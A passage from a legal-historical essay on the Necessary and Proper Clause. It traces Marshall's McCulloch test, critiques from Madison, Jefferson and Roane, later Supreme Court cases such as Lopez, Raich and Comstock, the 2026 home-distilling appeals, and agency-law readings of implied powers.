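- The means must be "plainly adapted to that end", so that one can see how it would help. Punishing mail theft obviously protects the mail.
- The Constitution must not prohibit the means. Congress could not punish a mail robber by passing a law that declared him guilty, because section 9 forbids bills of attainder.
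- The means must fit the "letter and spirit" of the Constitution, which seems to rule out some measures that no particular clause forbids.

Most of Marshall's rule follows Hamilton's natural relation test, but the reference to the Constitution's spirit is different. Hamilton had excluded means that were immoral or contrary to the purposes of political society in general, whereas Marshall referred only to the Constitution. Schwartz points out that the word "spirit" could give judges many more grounds for striking down a law. Marshall did not explain the word, and he did not need to in order to decide the bank's case.

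Marshall also did not answer Peter Porter's 1811 objection that carrying out a power is different from achieving its purpose. He switched between the two. He wrote of means that are a "direct mode of executing" the listed powers, which fits Porter's view, but his test requires means adapted to an "end", which is closer to Hamilton's. The difference hardly matters for punishing mail theft, but it could decide whether Congress may charter a bank on the grounds that it promotes trade.

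### Where Marshall differed from Hamilton

Hamilton began by claiming that every federal power is sovereign and therefore includes all suitable means. Marshall also called the federal government sovereign over the matters entrusted to it, but mainly to answer Maryland. His own argument began with what the people who granted the powers would have wanted. This starting point is easier to defend, because people who give someone a job usually want it done well.

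Hamilton had also said that federal powers "ought to be construed liberally", and Pinkney urged the Court to say the same. Schwartz observes that Marshall never used the word "liberal" for the right way to read the Constitution, and wrote of a "fair" or "just" construction instead. Marshall also left out Hamilton's resulting powers and his suggestion that a slighter connection might be enough when a law takes away nobody's existing rights.

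Marshall also differed from Hamilton in what he said about great powers. Hamilton had mocked people who thought of incorporation as "some great, independent, substantive thing". Marshall agreed that it was not, but he wrote that making war, levying taxes and regulating commerce are each "a great substantive and independent power" and cannot be treated as incidental to another. Hamilton had not needed to make this point, which sounds much more like Madison.

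How much Marshall conceded depends on what "independent" means. Schwartz, in his later article on enumerated powers, thinks Marshall borrowed Madison's words out of politeness but changed their meaning, so that a power is independent if Congress uses it as an end in itself, however large it is. The examples of the charity and the city support this reading because they show that incorporation serves other purposes, not that it is unimportant. The bank was also far too large for Marshall to have upheld it under a rule about size. But the reading has a problem, because Congress rarely levies a tax for its own sake either, but to pay for something. Later judges have used Marshall's remark to strike down federal laws.

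### The missing link to a listed power

Hamilton had connected the bank separately to the powers of taxing, borrowing, regulating trade and providing for defence. Marshall named several of these powers when he explained why implied powers exist, but he never said which of them the bank carried out. He wrote only that the bank was useful for the government's "fiscal operations" and that nobody still disputed this.

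Marshall's test is whether a means fits an end, so it is strange that he did not identify the end the bank served. Critics have complained about the omission ever since. Roane said in 1819 that the bank's supporters still had not agreed which power justified it. Schwartz quotes Currie, who wrote that Marshall "never bothered to explain" how the bank served any express power. Schwartz also quotes the legal historian G. Edward White, who thought Marshall reasoned this way when he did not want to look at an issue closely.

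Marshall replied to his critics in a series of newspaper articles under a pen name. According to Dunn's *McCulloch v. Maryland*, the ruling was the only one he ever defended this way. He repeated in the articles that the Court had upheld the bank simply because it was a useful and essential instrument of the government's fiscal operations. That does not quite answer the critics' complaint, because the Constitution does not list fiscal operations as a power. Tasks such as collecting taxes and storing, moving and paying out the money are themselves means of using other powers.

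Marshall's result holds for much of what the bank did, although his explanation leaves out a step that a reader can easily supply. Congress has express powers to tax and to borrow, and it has to keep and move the money somehow. But the bank also lent to merchants for profit and issued notes that circulated as money across the country, and handling the government's funds does not obviously require either. Schwartz notes that Marshall never said Congress could let the bank issue notes, although the lawsuit was about notes that the Baltimore branch had issued.

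White and Currie suspected that Marshall avoided the question because he did not think the bank could convincingly pass his own test. Schwartz thinks Marshall wanted to uphold the bank without deciding whether Congress could build roads and canals, then called internal improvements. Politicians were arguing fiercely over that power in 1819. Walter Jones had warned the Court that if Congress could charter a bank to regulate commerce, it could also create companies to build roads and canals. Pinkney had repeated Hamilton's example of the lighthouses, which would have supported federal works to help trade. Marshall did not mention lighthouses or connect the bank to commerce.

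This is a guess about motive, but it fits what Marshall left out, and the borrowing power alone would have given him an easy argument for the bank if he had only wanted to win. In his later article, Schwartz draws a much bolder conclusion from the same omission. He argues that because Marshall derived the bank from fiscal operations, which are themselves implied, Congress's powers are not limited to the listed ones and those that serve them. The omission is too little evidence for that conclusion. Marshall had written that a corporation could be incidental to "those powers which are expressly given", and nothing in his remarks on fiscal operations retracts this.

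### Who decides how necessary a law is

Marshall wrote that if a law is an appropriate means, the degree of its necessity "is to be discussed in another place", meaning Congress. Judges who examined it would "tread on legislative ground". He did not argue this at length, but the bank shows why he thought so. Whether the country needed a national bank or could manage with state banks depended on the state of credit, the reliability of the state banks and the cost of moving money. Members of Congress could investigate these things and change their minds later, while a court could only uphold the charter or strike it down.

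Hamilton had said that the degree of necessity could never affect the legal right to adopt a measure, no matter who was deciding. Marshall said only that judges should not inquire into the degree of necessity. His words leave open the possibility, which Jefferson could have accepted, that a member of Congress or a president considering a veto should still ask whether a law is necessary enough to be constitutional.

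Marshall wrote that judges would still strike down a law that the Constitution prohibits, or one that used a granted power as a pretext for some other end. They would decline to ask how necessary a law was only if it was "really calculated" to achieve something entrusted to the government. Courts therefore decide whether a law has a real connection to a federal purpose, and Congress decides whether that connection is strong enough to justify passing the law.

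Schwartz doubts that whether a real connection exists and how close it is are separate questions, because a judge who finds no real connection has in effect found the degree of connection too low. He is right that the two are hard to separate in close cases, but the distinction is familiar and usually workable. In trust law, for example, a court will hear beneficiaries' complaint that an expense had nothing to do with the trust, but it is much less willing to hear that the trustee could have found a better contractor.

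The bank's lawyers had asked the Court to defer to Congress even more than Marshall did. Daniel Webster wanted judges to uphold a law unless it had "no fair connection" with any federal power. Pinkney said Congress was at first sight a competent judge of its own powers, and that a court should step in only if Congress had "violently and unnaturally" forced a means into service. William Wirt, who argued alongside them, wanted judges to compare the means with the end and decide whether the connection was real. Marshall's rule is closest to Wirt's, and he never said that Congress could decide for itself how far its listed powers reach.

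### The ruling against Maryland's tax

After upholding the bank, Marshall ruled that Maryland could not tax it. He reasoned that valid federal laws are supreme, so a state may not destroy what Congress has lawfully created, and "the power to tax involves the power to destroy". Maryland asked the Court to trust the states not to abuse that power. Marshall answered that a legislature has a reason to be moderate when it taxes its own voters, but the bank belonged to a government created by the people of all the states, most of whom had no vote in Maryland. Congress could tax state banks because every state is represented in Congress. He thought judges should not decide how heavy a tax must be before it becomes abusive, so he struck down the whole tax. Maryland could still tax the bank's land like other land in the state, and its citizens' shares in the bank like their other property.

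### Why the rule does not allow every convenient means

Marshall's rule in *McCulloch* describes the means Congress may use as "appropriate" and "plainly adapted". It does not include the word "convenient", although people often summarise the case as allowing Congress any convenient means. Marshall used that word elsewhere in the opinion. He wrote that "necessary" can mean convenient, to show that it does not always mean indispensable, and he described the bank as "a convenient, a useful, and essential instrument".

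Marshall's rule may exclude a law that is merely convenient. For example, taxes would be easier to collect if everyone were good at arithmetic, so a federal law requiring all adults to take arithmetic lessons would be convenient for the Treasury. But it would be hard to call that law a direct mode of collecting taxes, or to say that Congress had plainly adapted it to that purpose. Even a well-adapted law is unconstitutional if its end is not a federal one, if the Constitution prohibits the means it uses, or if those means conflict with the Constitution's spirit.

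Marshall is partly to blame for the confusion over how strict his test is. Schwartz counts twenty-four different expressions in the opinion for the connection that "necessary and proper" requires. Some, such as "useful" and "conducive", are loose, while others, such as "direct" and "requisite", are fairly strict, so a reader can draw either a generous or a demanding test from them. Madison thought Marshall had adopted the generous one, and complained that he had given up "a definite connection between means and ends" for the discretion of the legislature, according to vLex's *McCulloch v. Maryland 4 Wheat. 316 (1819)*.

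The justices seem to have disagreed about how far the McCulloch decision went. In 1822 President James Monroe vetoed a bill to collect tolls on the Cumberland Road, a federal highway running west from Maryland. He sent the justices a long pamphlet in which he argued that Congress could pay for roads but not govern them, and that implied powers cover only what is "absolutely necessary". Justice William Johnson, claiming to speak for his colleagues, replied that the bank decision "completely commits them" to accepting federal post roads and military roads. Marshall wrote separately that Monroe's views seemed "most generally just", and that a general federal power over such works would burden the government and be of no use to the people.

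Monroe had just restated the strict test that Marshall rejected in *McCulloch*, but Marshall did not object in his letter to the president. He would have had an obvious reason to object if he believed the Court had given Congress every means it found convenient. Still, a polite letter to a president is weak evidence, and Marshall's doubts about roads were partly about policy.

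## Whether a test of means and ends leaves any limit

Marshall required a means to be plainly adapted to a legitimate end, but he did not say how many steps could separate the two. Opponents of the bank had argued since 1791 that if Congress could treat each means as a new end, and then choose further means to reach that end, it could eventually regulate anything.

### Madison's chain and Jefferson's

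In his speech against the bank, Madison set out the chain of reasoning that he thought the bill depended on:

1. Congress may borrow money. Borrowing is the end, and the accumulation of capital is the means, because people need capital before they can lend it.
2. Accumulating capital then becomes the end, and a bank is the means.
3. The bank then becomes the end, and the means are a charter, a monopoly and criminal penalties, perhaps including death.

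Madison gave examples of what similar chains of reasoning could justify. The East India Company and the South Sea Company had both lent money to the British government, so Congress could create companies like them under its power to borrow. Most British loans came from private fortunes, so Congress could do anything that helped people build up fortunes, such as granting monopolies in every industry. And if the power to borrow let Congress create the ability to lend, the power to tax would let it create the ability to pay taxes. That ability depends on the country's general wealth, so Congress could subsidise and regulate farming, manufacturing and trade.

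Jefferson made his version of the argument in April 1800, when he was vice president and the House had just sent the Senate a bill to incorporate a company to work copper mines in New Jersey. Schwartz quotes his letter about the bill to Edward Livingston, a New York congressman. Jefferson wrote that Congress may defend the nation, defence needs ships, ships need copper, copper needs mines, and mines need a company to work them. He compared this to "The House That Jack Built", the nursery rhyme in which every verse adds a link to the one before.

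Schwartz replies that the navy needed copper. Copper sheathing protected wooden hulls from salt water and marine organisms, and had become widespread during the American Revolution. He thinks it would have been reasonable for Congress to charter a mining company rather than buy copper from a country it might soon have to fight. In his view, Jefferson tried to show that implied powers were absurd but instead showed that it would be absurd to grant a power without them.

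Schwartz is right about the copper, but a navy that needs copper does not necessarily need Congress to create a copper company. The government could have bought from private mines, or New Jersey could have granted the charter. The step from mines to a company, the one Jefferson was complaining about, is the weakest in the chain. It would still hold if imports were unsafe and no mine could raise enough money without a federal charter. Whether the argument holds therefore depends on facts about the copper trade that Jefferson's joke leaves out.

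### Length, weak links and new ends

The number of steps in a chain of implied powers is a poor reason to reject it. Congress may establish post offices, so it may hire people to carry the mail, punish those who steal it, build prisons to hold the thieves and employ doctors to treat the prisoners. That chain is about as long as Jefferson's, and hardly anyone objects to it. The number also depends on how people describe the steps. Madison described three between borrowing and a charter, but Hamilton could say that the government would borrow from the bank.

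A long chain of means and ends deserves extra suspicion mainly because it has more places where a doubtful step can go unnoticed. If a chain has four steps, each with an independent 80 percent chance of working as its supporters expect, the last means has only about a 41 percent chance of serving the first end. If each step is 99 percent reliable, that chance is about 96 percent.

If Congress treats each means as a new end, it can arrive at a measure that does not serve the original power, even when every step is well justified. A monopoly would certainly help the bank, and the bank would help the government borrow. But the monopoly might help the bank only by enriching its shareholders, which would not help the government borrow and could even make its loans more expensive. A test that compares each step only with the one before would miss this, so the test should compare every proposed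 means with the power that the Constitution lists. Congress could perhaps charter a copper company to supply the navy, but it could not also give the company a monopoly on copper kettles just because that would benefit the company.

This remedy does not stop all of Madison's chains of means and ends, though. A richer country pays more tax, so a subsidy for farmers might serve the taxing power itself, not only an intermediate goal. To exclude the subsidy, the test must also require a fairly direct connection. Congress could then make people pay the taxes they owe, but could not claim power over everything that affects their ability to pay.

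How far the test limits power therefore depends heavily on the word a court uses for the connection between means and end. A long chain of means can pass a test of usefulness, because whatever helps a useful means usually helps the end too, but it can fail a test of directness, because two direct steps can add up to an indirect one. Marshall's critics noticed that he used both kinds of word in *McCulloch*.

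### Roane, Madison and Marshall in 1819

Spencer Roane, a judge on Virginia's highest court, attacked the decision in the *Richmond Enquirer* in June 1819, writing as "Hampden". He accepted that Congress had implied powers, and Schwartz quotes his concession that the listed powers bring with them "such additional powers as are fairly incidental to them". But he used "incidental" in its common-law sense, where an incident belongs to a more important thing, as a right to cross a neighbour's field may belong to a house. He thought Marshall had replaced that close relation with mere convenience.

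Marshall replied as "A Friend of the Constitution". He argued that the means of carrying out a power are part of that power, not additional powers that need their own justification. He also denied that Congress could choose any means it liked, and wrote that it could not change the law of inheritance under the pretext of collecting taxes. But if a means was direct, natural and appropriate, only the voters could overrule Congress on whether it was needed. Those adjectives are stricter than much of the language in *McCulloch*, and "natural" could have come from Randolph.

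Roane sent his essays to Madison, who answered on 2 September. The *Letter from James Madison to Spencer Roane* extended Madison's argument of 1791, in which a chain of implied powers ran in one direction, outwards from borrowing. Madison now pointed out that a legislature can also swap the end and the means. He recalled that before the Revolution, Parliament had collected duties on American trade and called them either a tax to regulate trade or a regulation of trade to raise a tax, whichever suited it at the time. Because everything in an economy is connected, he thought a power over one thing could become a power over all the others unless "some obvious and precise affinity" limited it.

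Madison also answered Marshall's argument that people who grant great powers must want the government to have suitable means. That is a fair assumption about a single state, he wrote, because if its government lacks a useful power, nobody has it. In the United States the people also kept their state governments, which can use many of the powers Congress lacks, so the usefulness of a power is no reason to presume Congress has it. This is one of the best replies to *McCulloch*, although it is weaker for things the states cannot do separately, such as moving federal money across the country.

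Instead of Jefferson's test, Madison wanted a "reasonable medium" between reading the Constitution as strictly as a criminal statute and reading it so loosely that its character changed. Jefferson was less restrained in his *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Spencer Roane*, dated four days after Madison's letter. He wrote of the Hampden essays, "I subscribe to every tittle of them", and argued that each branch of the government must decide for itself what the Constitution means.

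### The tobacco monopoly

Marshall had promised in *McCulloch* that the Court would strike down a law if Congress used its powers as a pretext for ends that the Constitution had not entrusted to it. Madison thought the promise was nearly worthless. His example was the old government of France, which reportedly granted monopolies in goods such as tobacco so that a few people would grow rich enough to lend to it. The Court could strike down such a monopoly if Congress granted it merely to enrich the holders, but not if Congress granted it to create lenders. Borrowing is a listed power, so creating lenders would serve a lawful end, and the Court had promised not to ask how necessary a law was.

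The example shows that the pretext rule applies to a legislature that hides its purpose, but not to one that sincerely reasons through many steps from a lawful purpose to an alarming measure. In Marshall's own example, too, a Congress that honestly believed a new inheritance law would make taxes easier to collect would not be using taxes as a pretext. Marshall would presumably have answered that such a law was not a direct or natural way to collect taxes, but then the real limit is the directness of the means, and the pretext rule adds little.

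Madison overstated his case when he suggested that the Court had given up all control. Marshall had said that a law must be "really calculated" to achieve an end entrusted to the government, so a court could still ask whether a tobacco monopoly would produce any lenders. But such a monopoly might pass that test, since by Madison's account one had produced lenders in France.

### Jackson's veto

In 1832 Congress passed a bill to renew the second bank's charter, which was due to expire four years later. President Andrew Jackson vetoed the bill on 10 July. Supporters of the bank said that *McCulloch* had settled the constitutional question. Jackson replied in his veto message that the judges' opinion had no more authority over Congress than Congress's opinion had over the judges, and that the president was independent of both.

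Jackson also had a narrower argument, which did not require him to reject the decision. Marshall had said that the legislature should judge the degree of a law's necessity. Because the president takes part in legislation through the veto, Jackson concluded that he and Congress had to make that judgment themselves. He then examined the charter's features and argued, for example, that the bank had far more capital than its public duties required and that the excess served private purposes. He objected to its exclusive privileges on similar grounds.

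This is a fair reading of Marshall, and it gives the test some force when elected officials apply it, because a president can examine each feature of a bill, while the Court had asked only whether a bank was a suitable means. But the test then limits Congress only when the president disagrees with Congress. The Senate failed to override the veto, and the bank lost its federal charter in 1836.

### Pretext in the courts

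The Supreme Court took Marshall's pretext rule most seriously between 1918 and 1936. In *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918) it struck down a law that barred goods from interstate trade if they came from factories that employed young children. The majority thought Congress was really regulating manufacturing, which the Constitution had left to the states. Congress then put a 10 percent tax on the profits of such employers. The Court struck that down too, in *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture* (1922), because it found the tax was a penalty in disguise. In *United States v. Butler* (1936) it used Marshall's language about pretext against a federal programme that taxed the processors of crops and paid farmers to grow less.

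The Court largely abandoned this approach in *United States v. Darby* (1941), which concerned a Georgia lumber company accused of underpaying its workers. The justices unanimously upheld a federal minimum wage, overruled *Hammer*, and said that courts should not judge Congress's motives for regulating interstate commerce. In 1964, in a case about an Atlanta motel that refused Black guests, the Court upheld the ban on racial discrimination in hotels as a regulation of commerce. Congress plainly wanted to end a moral wrong, but the Court said this did not make the law any less valid.

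Schwartz calls laws of this kind means-ends reversal, because Congress uses a listed power, over commerce, to pursue an unlisted end. Marshall's words about pretext seem to forbid that. But the hotel law did regulate commerce, and discrimination did discourage travel. If a good commercial reason is enough to uphold a law, the pretext rule will rarely invalidate one, because Congress can nearly always supply such a reason. If any other motive makes a law invalid, courts would have to strike down widely accepted laws, such as an embargo imposed for foreign policy reasons. Courts have mostly avoided the problem by looking at what a law does instead of why Congress passed it.

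### Paper money

The Legal Tender Cases tested a chain of means and ends that began with the war and borrowing powers. In February 1862, during the Civil War, Congress issued paper notes that holders could not exchange for gold, and required creditors to accept them in payment of debts. The Constitution lets Congress coin and borrow money, but lists no power to make paper legal tender.

In 1860 a Mrs Hepburn promised to pay Henry Griswold $11,250 on 20 February 1862, five days before the act. She missed the date and later offered the new notes. In *Hepburn v. Griswold* (1870) the Court held that Griswold did not have to accept them for a debt older than the act. Chief Justice Salmon Chase, who had himself issued the notes as Treasury Secretary, made an argument much like Madison's. The government's lawyers said that the notes helped to pay for the war. Chase asked whether any federal power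 did not involve the use of money. If spending on a war could justify making creditors accept the notes, then so could spending on post offices. He also thought that a law that weakened existing contracts did not meet Marshall's condition about the Constitution's spirit.

Fifteen months after its earlier decision, and with two new justices, the Court reversed itself by five votes to four in *Knox v. Lee* (1871). The dispute was over whether Knox could pay damages to Lee in notes. Justice William Strong's opinion upheld the act that made the notes legal tender, stressing how close the government had come to collapse. He added that a power could follow from several listed powers together, much as Hamilton had argued with his "aggregate view". In *Juilliard v. Greenman* (1884), the Court held that Congress could make notes legal tender in peacetime as well, and that whether the country needed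 them was for Congress to decide.

The wartime decision is easier to defend than the peacetime one. In 1862 the government had to pay soldiers and suppliers at once, and people would accept its notes more readily if they could use them to pay their own debts. Chase doubted that the rule had made much difference, since other notes had circulated without it, but he was disputing one step in a fairly short argument. By 1884, when the emergency was long over, the Court relied on a general power over the currency that it assembled from several clauses and from what other governments could do. It is hard to say what that power would have excluded.

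### Homegrown marijuana

The Supreme Court rejected a chain of inferences in *United States v. Lopez* (1995). A student had taken a handgun to his high school in San Antonio, and the government defended a federal ban on guns near schools as a regulation of interstate commerce. It argued that guns lead to violent crime, which raises insurance costs and discourages travel. It also argued that guns disrupt teaching, which leaves workers less skilled and weakens the economy. By five votes to four, the Court declined to "pile inference upon inference." Each step was plausible, but the same reasoning would have let Congress regulate anything that affects how well children learn.

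Ten years later, *Gonzales v. Raich* tested the limit again. California allowed patients to use marijuana on a doctor's recommendation, and federal law banned it altogether. Diane Monson grew six plants for her own use, and federal agents destroyed them. Angel Raich got hers free from two people who grew it for her. Nobody had bought or sold anything or crossed a state line. The Court still ruled against the two women, six to three. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that Congress could reasonably think homegrown marijuana, taken as a whole, affected the national market.

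Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but relied on the Necessary and Proper Clause. He reasoned that Congress may ban the interstate trade in a drug, and that this ban would fail if it exempted homegrown marijuana, which looks the same as any other and can be sold at any moment. Congress could therefore regulate local conduct that was not itself commerce if doing so was a reasonable way to make a valid regulation of commerce work. Schwartz observes that no other justice since 1942 has said plainly that *McCulloch* applies to the commerce power.

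Scalia's approach explains the difference between the two cases better than Stevens's does. In *Lopez* there was no wider regulation for the gun ban to protect, so the government had to connect guns to commerce through their effects on society. In *Raich* the ban on local activity closed a gap in an existing scheme. But under Scalia's approach, Congress gains power over more local activity by adopting a broader scheme, because more of that activity may undermine it. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in *Raich*, thought that if Congress could regulate Monson's plants, it could regulate virtually anything.

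### Prisoners who had served their time

The justices discussed chains of means most directly in *United States v. Comstock* (2010). A 2006 law let the federal government keep a prisoner in custody after his sentence ended if a court found him mentally ill and sexually dangerous. The government certified Graydon Comstock as dangerous six days before he was due to be released after serving a sentence for receiving child pornography.

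No listed power mentions prisons or mental illness. Justice Stephen Breyer explained that Congress may make something a crime in order to carry out a listed power such as regulating commerce. It may then imprison offenders, run the prisons, and protect the public from the people in them. Comstock's lawyers argued that an implied power could be only one step away from a listed one. Breyer rejected that rule, pointing out that prisons themselves would fail it. The Court upheld the law by seven votes to two, and Breyer gave five considerations:

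- The Necessary and Proper Clause is broad.
- The federal government had long provided mental health care for its prisoners and sometimes detained them for it.
- Congress had good reasons for the law, because the government is responsible for dangerous people in its custody.
- The law respected the states, which could take over custody of a prisoner if they wished.
- The law was narrow, since it covered only people already in federal custody.

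Breyer did not say how much weight each consideration carries or whether a law must satisfy all of them. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who agreed only with the result, wrote that the test is the strength of the chain connecting a law to an enumerated power, not the number of its links. This correctly answers Comstock's argument, but Kennedy did not explain how to measure the chain's strength.

Thomas dissented, with Scalia joining most of his opinion. He argued that each law must itself help carry out a listed power, and that helping some other implied power is not enough. Punishing a mail thief protects the mail, and so do the prison that holds him and its rules. But in Thomas's view, detaining a man after his sentence because he might commit a sexual offence, which is usually a matter for state law, does not help carry out any listed power.

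Thomas's test works better for a chain of implied powers because it prevents each means from becoming a new end, but it can give harsh results. Breyer asked what should happen if a federal prisoner caught a dangerous infectious disease shortly before his release. Almost everyone would want the government to hold him for a while, though this would not protect the mail either. A defender of Thomas could reply that anyone who locks people up must release them safely, so a short quarantine is part of running a prison. Indefinite detention is harder to justify that way. Breyer could answer that the government may have made matters worse by removing the prisoner from the state that would otherwise have looked after him.

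### The ban on distilling at home

In April 2026 two federal appeals courts, ruling eleven days apart, applied *McCulloch* to the federal ban on home distilling and reached opposite conclusions. The ban dates from 1868 and is part of a system for collecting the tax on spirits, which is now generally $13.50 on a gallon at 50 percent alcohol. An offender faces up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Both courts accepted that the ban is not itself a tax, but they disagreed about whether it was a necessary and proper means of collecting one.

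On 10 April 2026, the Fifth Circuit struck down the ban on home distilling in *McNutt v. US Department of Justice*, a case brought by four hobbyists and their association. Judge Edith Jones reasoned that the tax attaches as soon as a spirit exists, so a law that stops people from making spirits can only reduce revenue. Congress could instead license home distillers and punish those who did not pay, she reasoned. She relied on *United States v. Dewitt* (1869), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on selling certain lamp oils. The government had argued that the ban would increase sales of other oils, which it taxed, but the Court called that link "too remote and too uncertain". Jones also warned that if Congress could ban an activity because people might hide it from the tax collector, it could ban home businesses and remote work.

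On 21 April, the Sixth Circuit upheld the ban in a case brought by John Ream, an Ohio brewery owner. In *Ream v. U.S. Dep't of the Treasury* (2026), Judge Raymond Kethledge agreed that the ban might reduce revenue directly, but wrote that Congress "can take account of causal chains longer than that". Stills are easier to hide in houses than in licensed distilleries, and officers cannot easily search houses day and night. Congress could expect many home distillers to evade the tax and home spirits to replace taxed ones, so the ban would move drinkers from untaxed spirits to taxed ones. One judge dissented, but only because he thought Ream had no right to sue yet.

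Kethledge has the better argument on revenue. A law against smuggling also collects no tax by itself, but it makes people more likely to pay. A House committee that investigated evasion in 1867 reported that it believed at least seven-eighths of all spirits had escaped the tax. *Dewitt* is weaker support for Jones than it first appears, because Congress did not tax the oil it had banned, so there was no evasion to prevent. *Dewitt* does cast doubt on Kethledge's reasoning about moving drinkers to other products, and he did not discuss the case.

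Jones also used Marshall's word "pretext", but she did not identify any hidden purpose behind what Congress did in 1868. Kethledge found that Congress's purpose really was to collect revenue. Jones's more serious objection, which did not depend on Congress's motives, was that the government's theory of how the means served the end had no stopping point.

Ream had made the same objection, saying that Congress could put a tiny tax on bread and then forbid people to bake at home. Kethledge answered that the limit comes from the facts, because whether a means is plainly adapted to an end depends on evidence. For spirits, Congress had a long history of evasion to consider and a month of testimony. It has nothing comparable for bread. This limit is real, and it deals with remote work too, since a ban would probably cost the Treasury far more than it saved. But it works only if judges check the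 evidence. Kethledge relied on findings from the 1860s and saw no reason to think anything had changed, partly because Ream had not argued that it had. Jones thought the economics of home distilling, and the government's ability to investigate it, were now very different.

The government asked the Supreme Court to review the Fifth Circuit's decision. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026) ask whether the ban is necessary and proper for carrying out the power to tax, and do not rely on the power over commerce. The justices agreed on 19 October to hear the case and gave the distillers until 13 January 2027 to file their brief, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Department of Justice, et al. v. Scott McNutt, et al* (2026). Kunzelman (2026) reports in *Supreme Court agrees to review a Reconstruction-era ban on distilling spirits* that the distillers'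 lawyers are pressing the chain argument, saying the government's reasoning would let Congress ban cooking and gardening at home.

### Whether the list has to exclude anything

All these arguments rest on the assumption that something is wrong with a chain of means and ends if it reaches everything. Richard Primus denies this in *The Oldest Constitutional Question* (2025). He argues that the Constitution lists Congress's powers to grant them, and that nothing requires the list to leave any subject out. If an employer listed an accountant's duties one by one to avoid confusion, and the list turned out to cover all the firm's financial work, nobody would conclude that the employer must have meant to withhold something. In Primus's view, the limits on Congress come mainly from express prohibitions, such as those in the Bill of Rights, and from the political process.

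The usual reply cites the Tenth Amendment, but Primus can answer that the amendment reserves only the powers the Constitution has not delegated, without specifying how extensive they are. In *Lopez* the Court also quoted Marshall's 1824 remark that an enumeration "presupposes something not enumerated". On Primus's reading, which is the more natural one, Marshall was discussing only the three kinds of commerce that the Commerce Clause names, and meant that the clause leaves out a fourth, trade within a single state.

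The ratification debates are a bigger problem for Primus. As Madison reminded the House in 1791, the Constitution's supporters had defended the lack of a bill of rights by saying that Congress had only the listed powers, which makes little sense if those powers could reach everything. Primus can say that some supporters did not believe their own argument, or that they were only trying to win the debate, but voters heard the promise either way. He argues persuasively that a list need not exclude anything important, but it doesn't follow that this one excludes nothing. A judge in the distilling case would still have to decide whether the ban carries out the power to tax.

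Schwartz reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. He starts from his point that the listed powers cannot work without unlisted ones, which nobody can write out in advance because they change with circumstances and with new ideas about policy. He concludes that a list that depends on an open-ended set of other powers cannot limit the government. He also argues that requiring implied powers to always serve listed ones does not help, because Congress has broken that rule since the early days of the republic and lawyers have never properly explained how it would confine Congress.

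Schwartz is right that nobody can list the means in advance, but Roane and Madison accepted that and still thought a means had to be closely connected to a listed power. The middle meaning of "necessary" that Calabresi, Kostial and Lawson found would also leave Congress a wide but limited choice of means. Such a standard is vague, and judges would apply it unevenly, as the two distilling decisions show. It would still exclude some laws, such as the one struck down in *Lopez*.

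Two of Schwartz's colleagues raised a similar objection with him using everyday examples, including a babysitter told to put a child to bed at eight. He replied that the comparison is poor because the instruction is meant to restrict the sitter, while most of the listed powers are not worded as restrictions. He added that even this sitter has some discretion, and may read the child a story, offer warm milk or let him run about until he is tired. That is true, but the sitter still may not let the child stay up until nine.

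## Whether important powers can be implied

Madison told the House in 1791 that the drafters of the Constitution would probably not have left an important power for readers to infer. Marshall's decision in McCulloch seemed to weaken that rule greatly, since the bank he upheld was one of the most powerful institutions in the country. But legal scholars have since found support for Madison's rule in the eighteenth-century law of agency, which governs people who act for others, and Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the rule in 2012.

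### The steward and the estate

In 2004 the legal scholar Robert Natelson proposed that the Committee of Detail took the phrase "necessary and proper" from private law. As Calabresi and colleagues explain, documents that appointed an agent often listed his powers and ended with a general phrase covering whatever else the work required. Natelson found at least five standard versions of that phrase, including "necessary and proper." Gary Lawson, one of Calabresi's co-authors, has helped to develop this into a reading of the whole Constitution as a document in which the people appoint agents. James Iredell, later a Supreme Court justice, expressed a similar idea at North Carolina's ratifying convention, where he called the Constitution a "great power of attorney."

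This would explain why the Convention hardly discussed the clause. The lawyers on the committee would have known such phrases well. Lawson argues that ordinary readers knew them too, because nearly everyone at some point served as an executor, guardian or manager, or needed one.

In the Independence Institute's *Implied Powers in the Constitution* (2025), Natelson gives two rules for implying a power that a document did not mention. The unlisted power had to be less important than the listed power it served. It also had to be either a customary way of using that power or reasonably necessary for using it, meaning that the agent's work would suffer badly without it.

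Suppose a landowner appoints a steward to manage an estate and says nothing about leases or sales. The steward may let a field for a short term, because short leases are minor compared with running the estate and stewards customarily granted them. He may not sell the field, even at an excellent price, because the power to sell is too important to assume and selling land is not a usual part of managing it. Now suppose the owner also authorizes him in writing to sell a mine in the middle of the estate. The buyer could not reach the mine without crossing the owner's land, so the steward may also grant a right of way. The owner did not mention one, but it is less important than the mine, and the mine would be useless without it.

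These rules applied only where the owner's instructions were silent. An owner could rule out every unlisted power, as the Articles of Confederation did with the word "expressly", or could let the agent do whatever the agent judged necessary. The Constitution uses the second kind of wording for the president, who may recommend to Congress such measures "as he shall judge necessary and expedient". The Necessary and Proper Clause has no such wording, which counts somewhat against leaving it entirely to Congress to judge how necessary a measure is. However, Marshall based that part of his ruling on the role of judges, not on the clause's wording.

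On this reading, "proper" serves a separate purpose. Natelson has argued that it reminded agents of their fiduciary duties, which the law imposes on anyone trusted with another person's affairs. These include acting in good faith, taking reasonable care and treating the people one serves impartially. A steward who leased the field to his brother at half the usual rent would be using a customary power improperly. Lawson and Patricia Granger instead think a proper law is one that belongs to Congress to make, so that it does not take over the work of the president, the courts or the states. Samuel Johnson's dictionary, which Calabresi and colleagues quote, defines "proper" as "peculiar", which supports Lawson and Granger, but also as "fit" and "suitable", which are closer to Marshall's reading. Natelson and Lawson both treat "proper" as a further condition, which is more plausible than Marshall's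 suggestion that it softened "necessary".

### Why a constitution may differ from a private instruction

A steward who needs more authority can ask the owner for it, but Congress normally needs a constitutional amendment, which requires the agreement of two-thirds of each house and three-quarters of the states. Applying the strict private rules for stewards to a government could therefore be dangerous.

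A good example is *Hawtayne v. Bourne* (1841), which Justice Neil Gorsuch described in his opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court tariff case *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The manager of an English mine had borrowed money on the owners' credit. The court held that he had no authority to do so, because borrowing was not part of the usual way of running a mine, and that even a sudden emergency would not have given him that authority. The same rule is more dangerous for a government, which could lose a war by following it, than for the owners of a mine, who at worst lose the mine.

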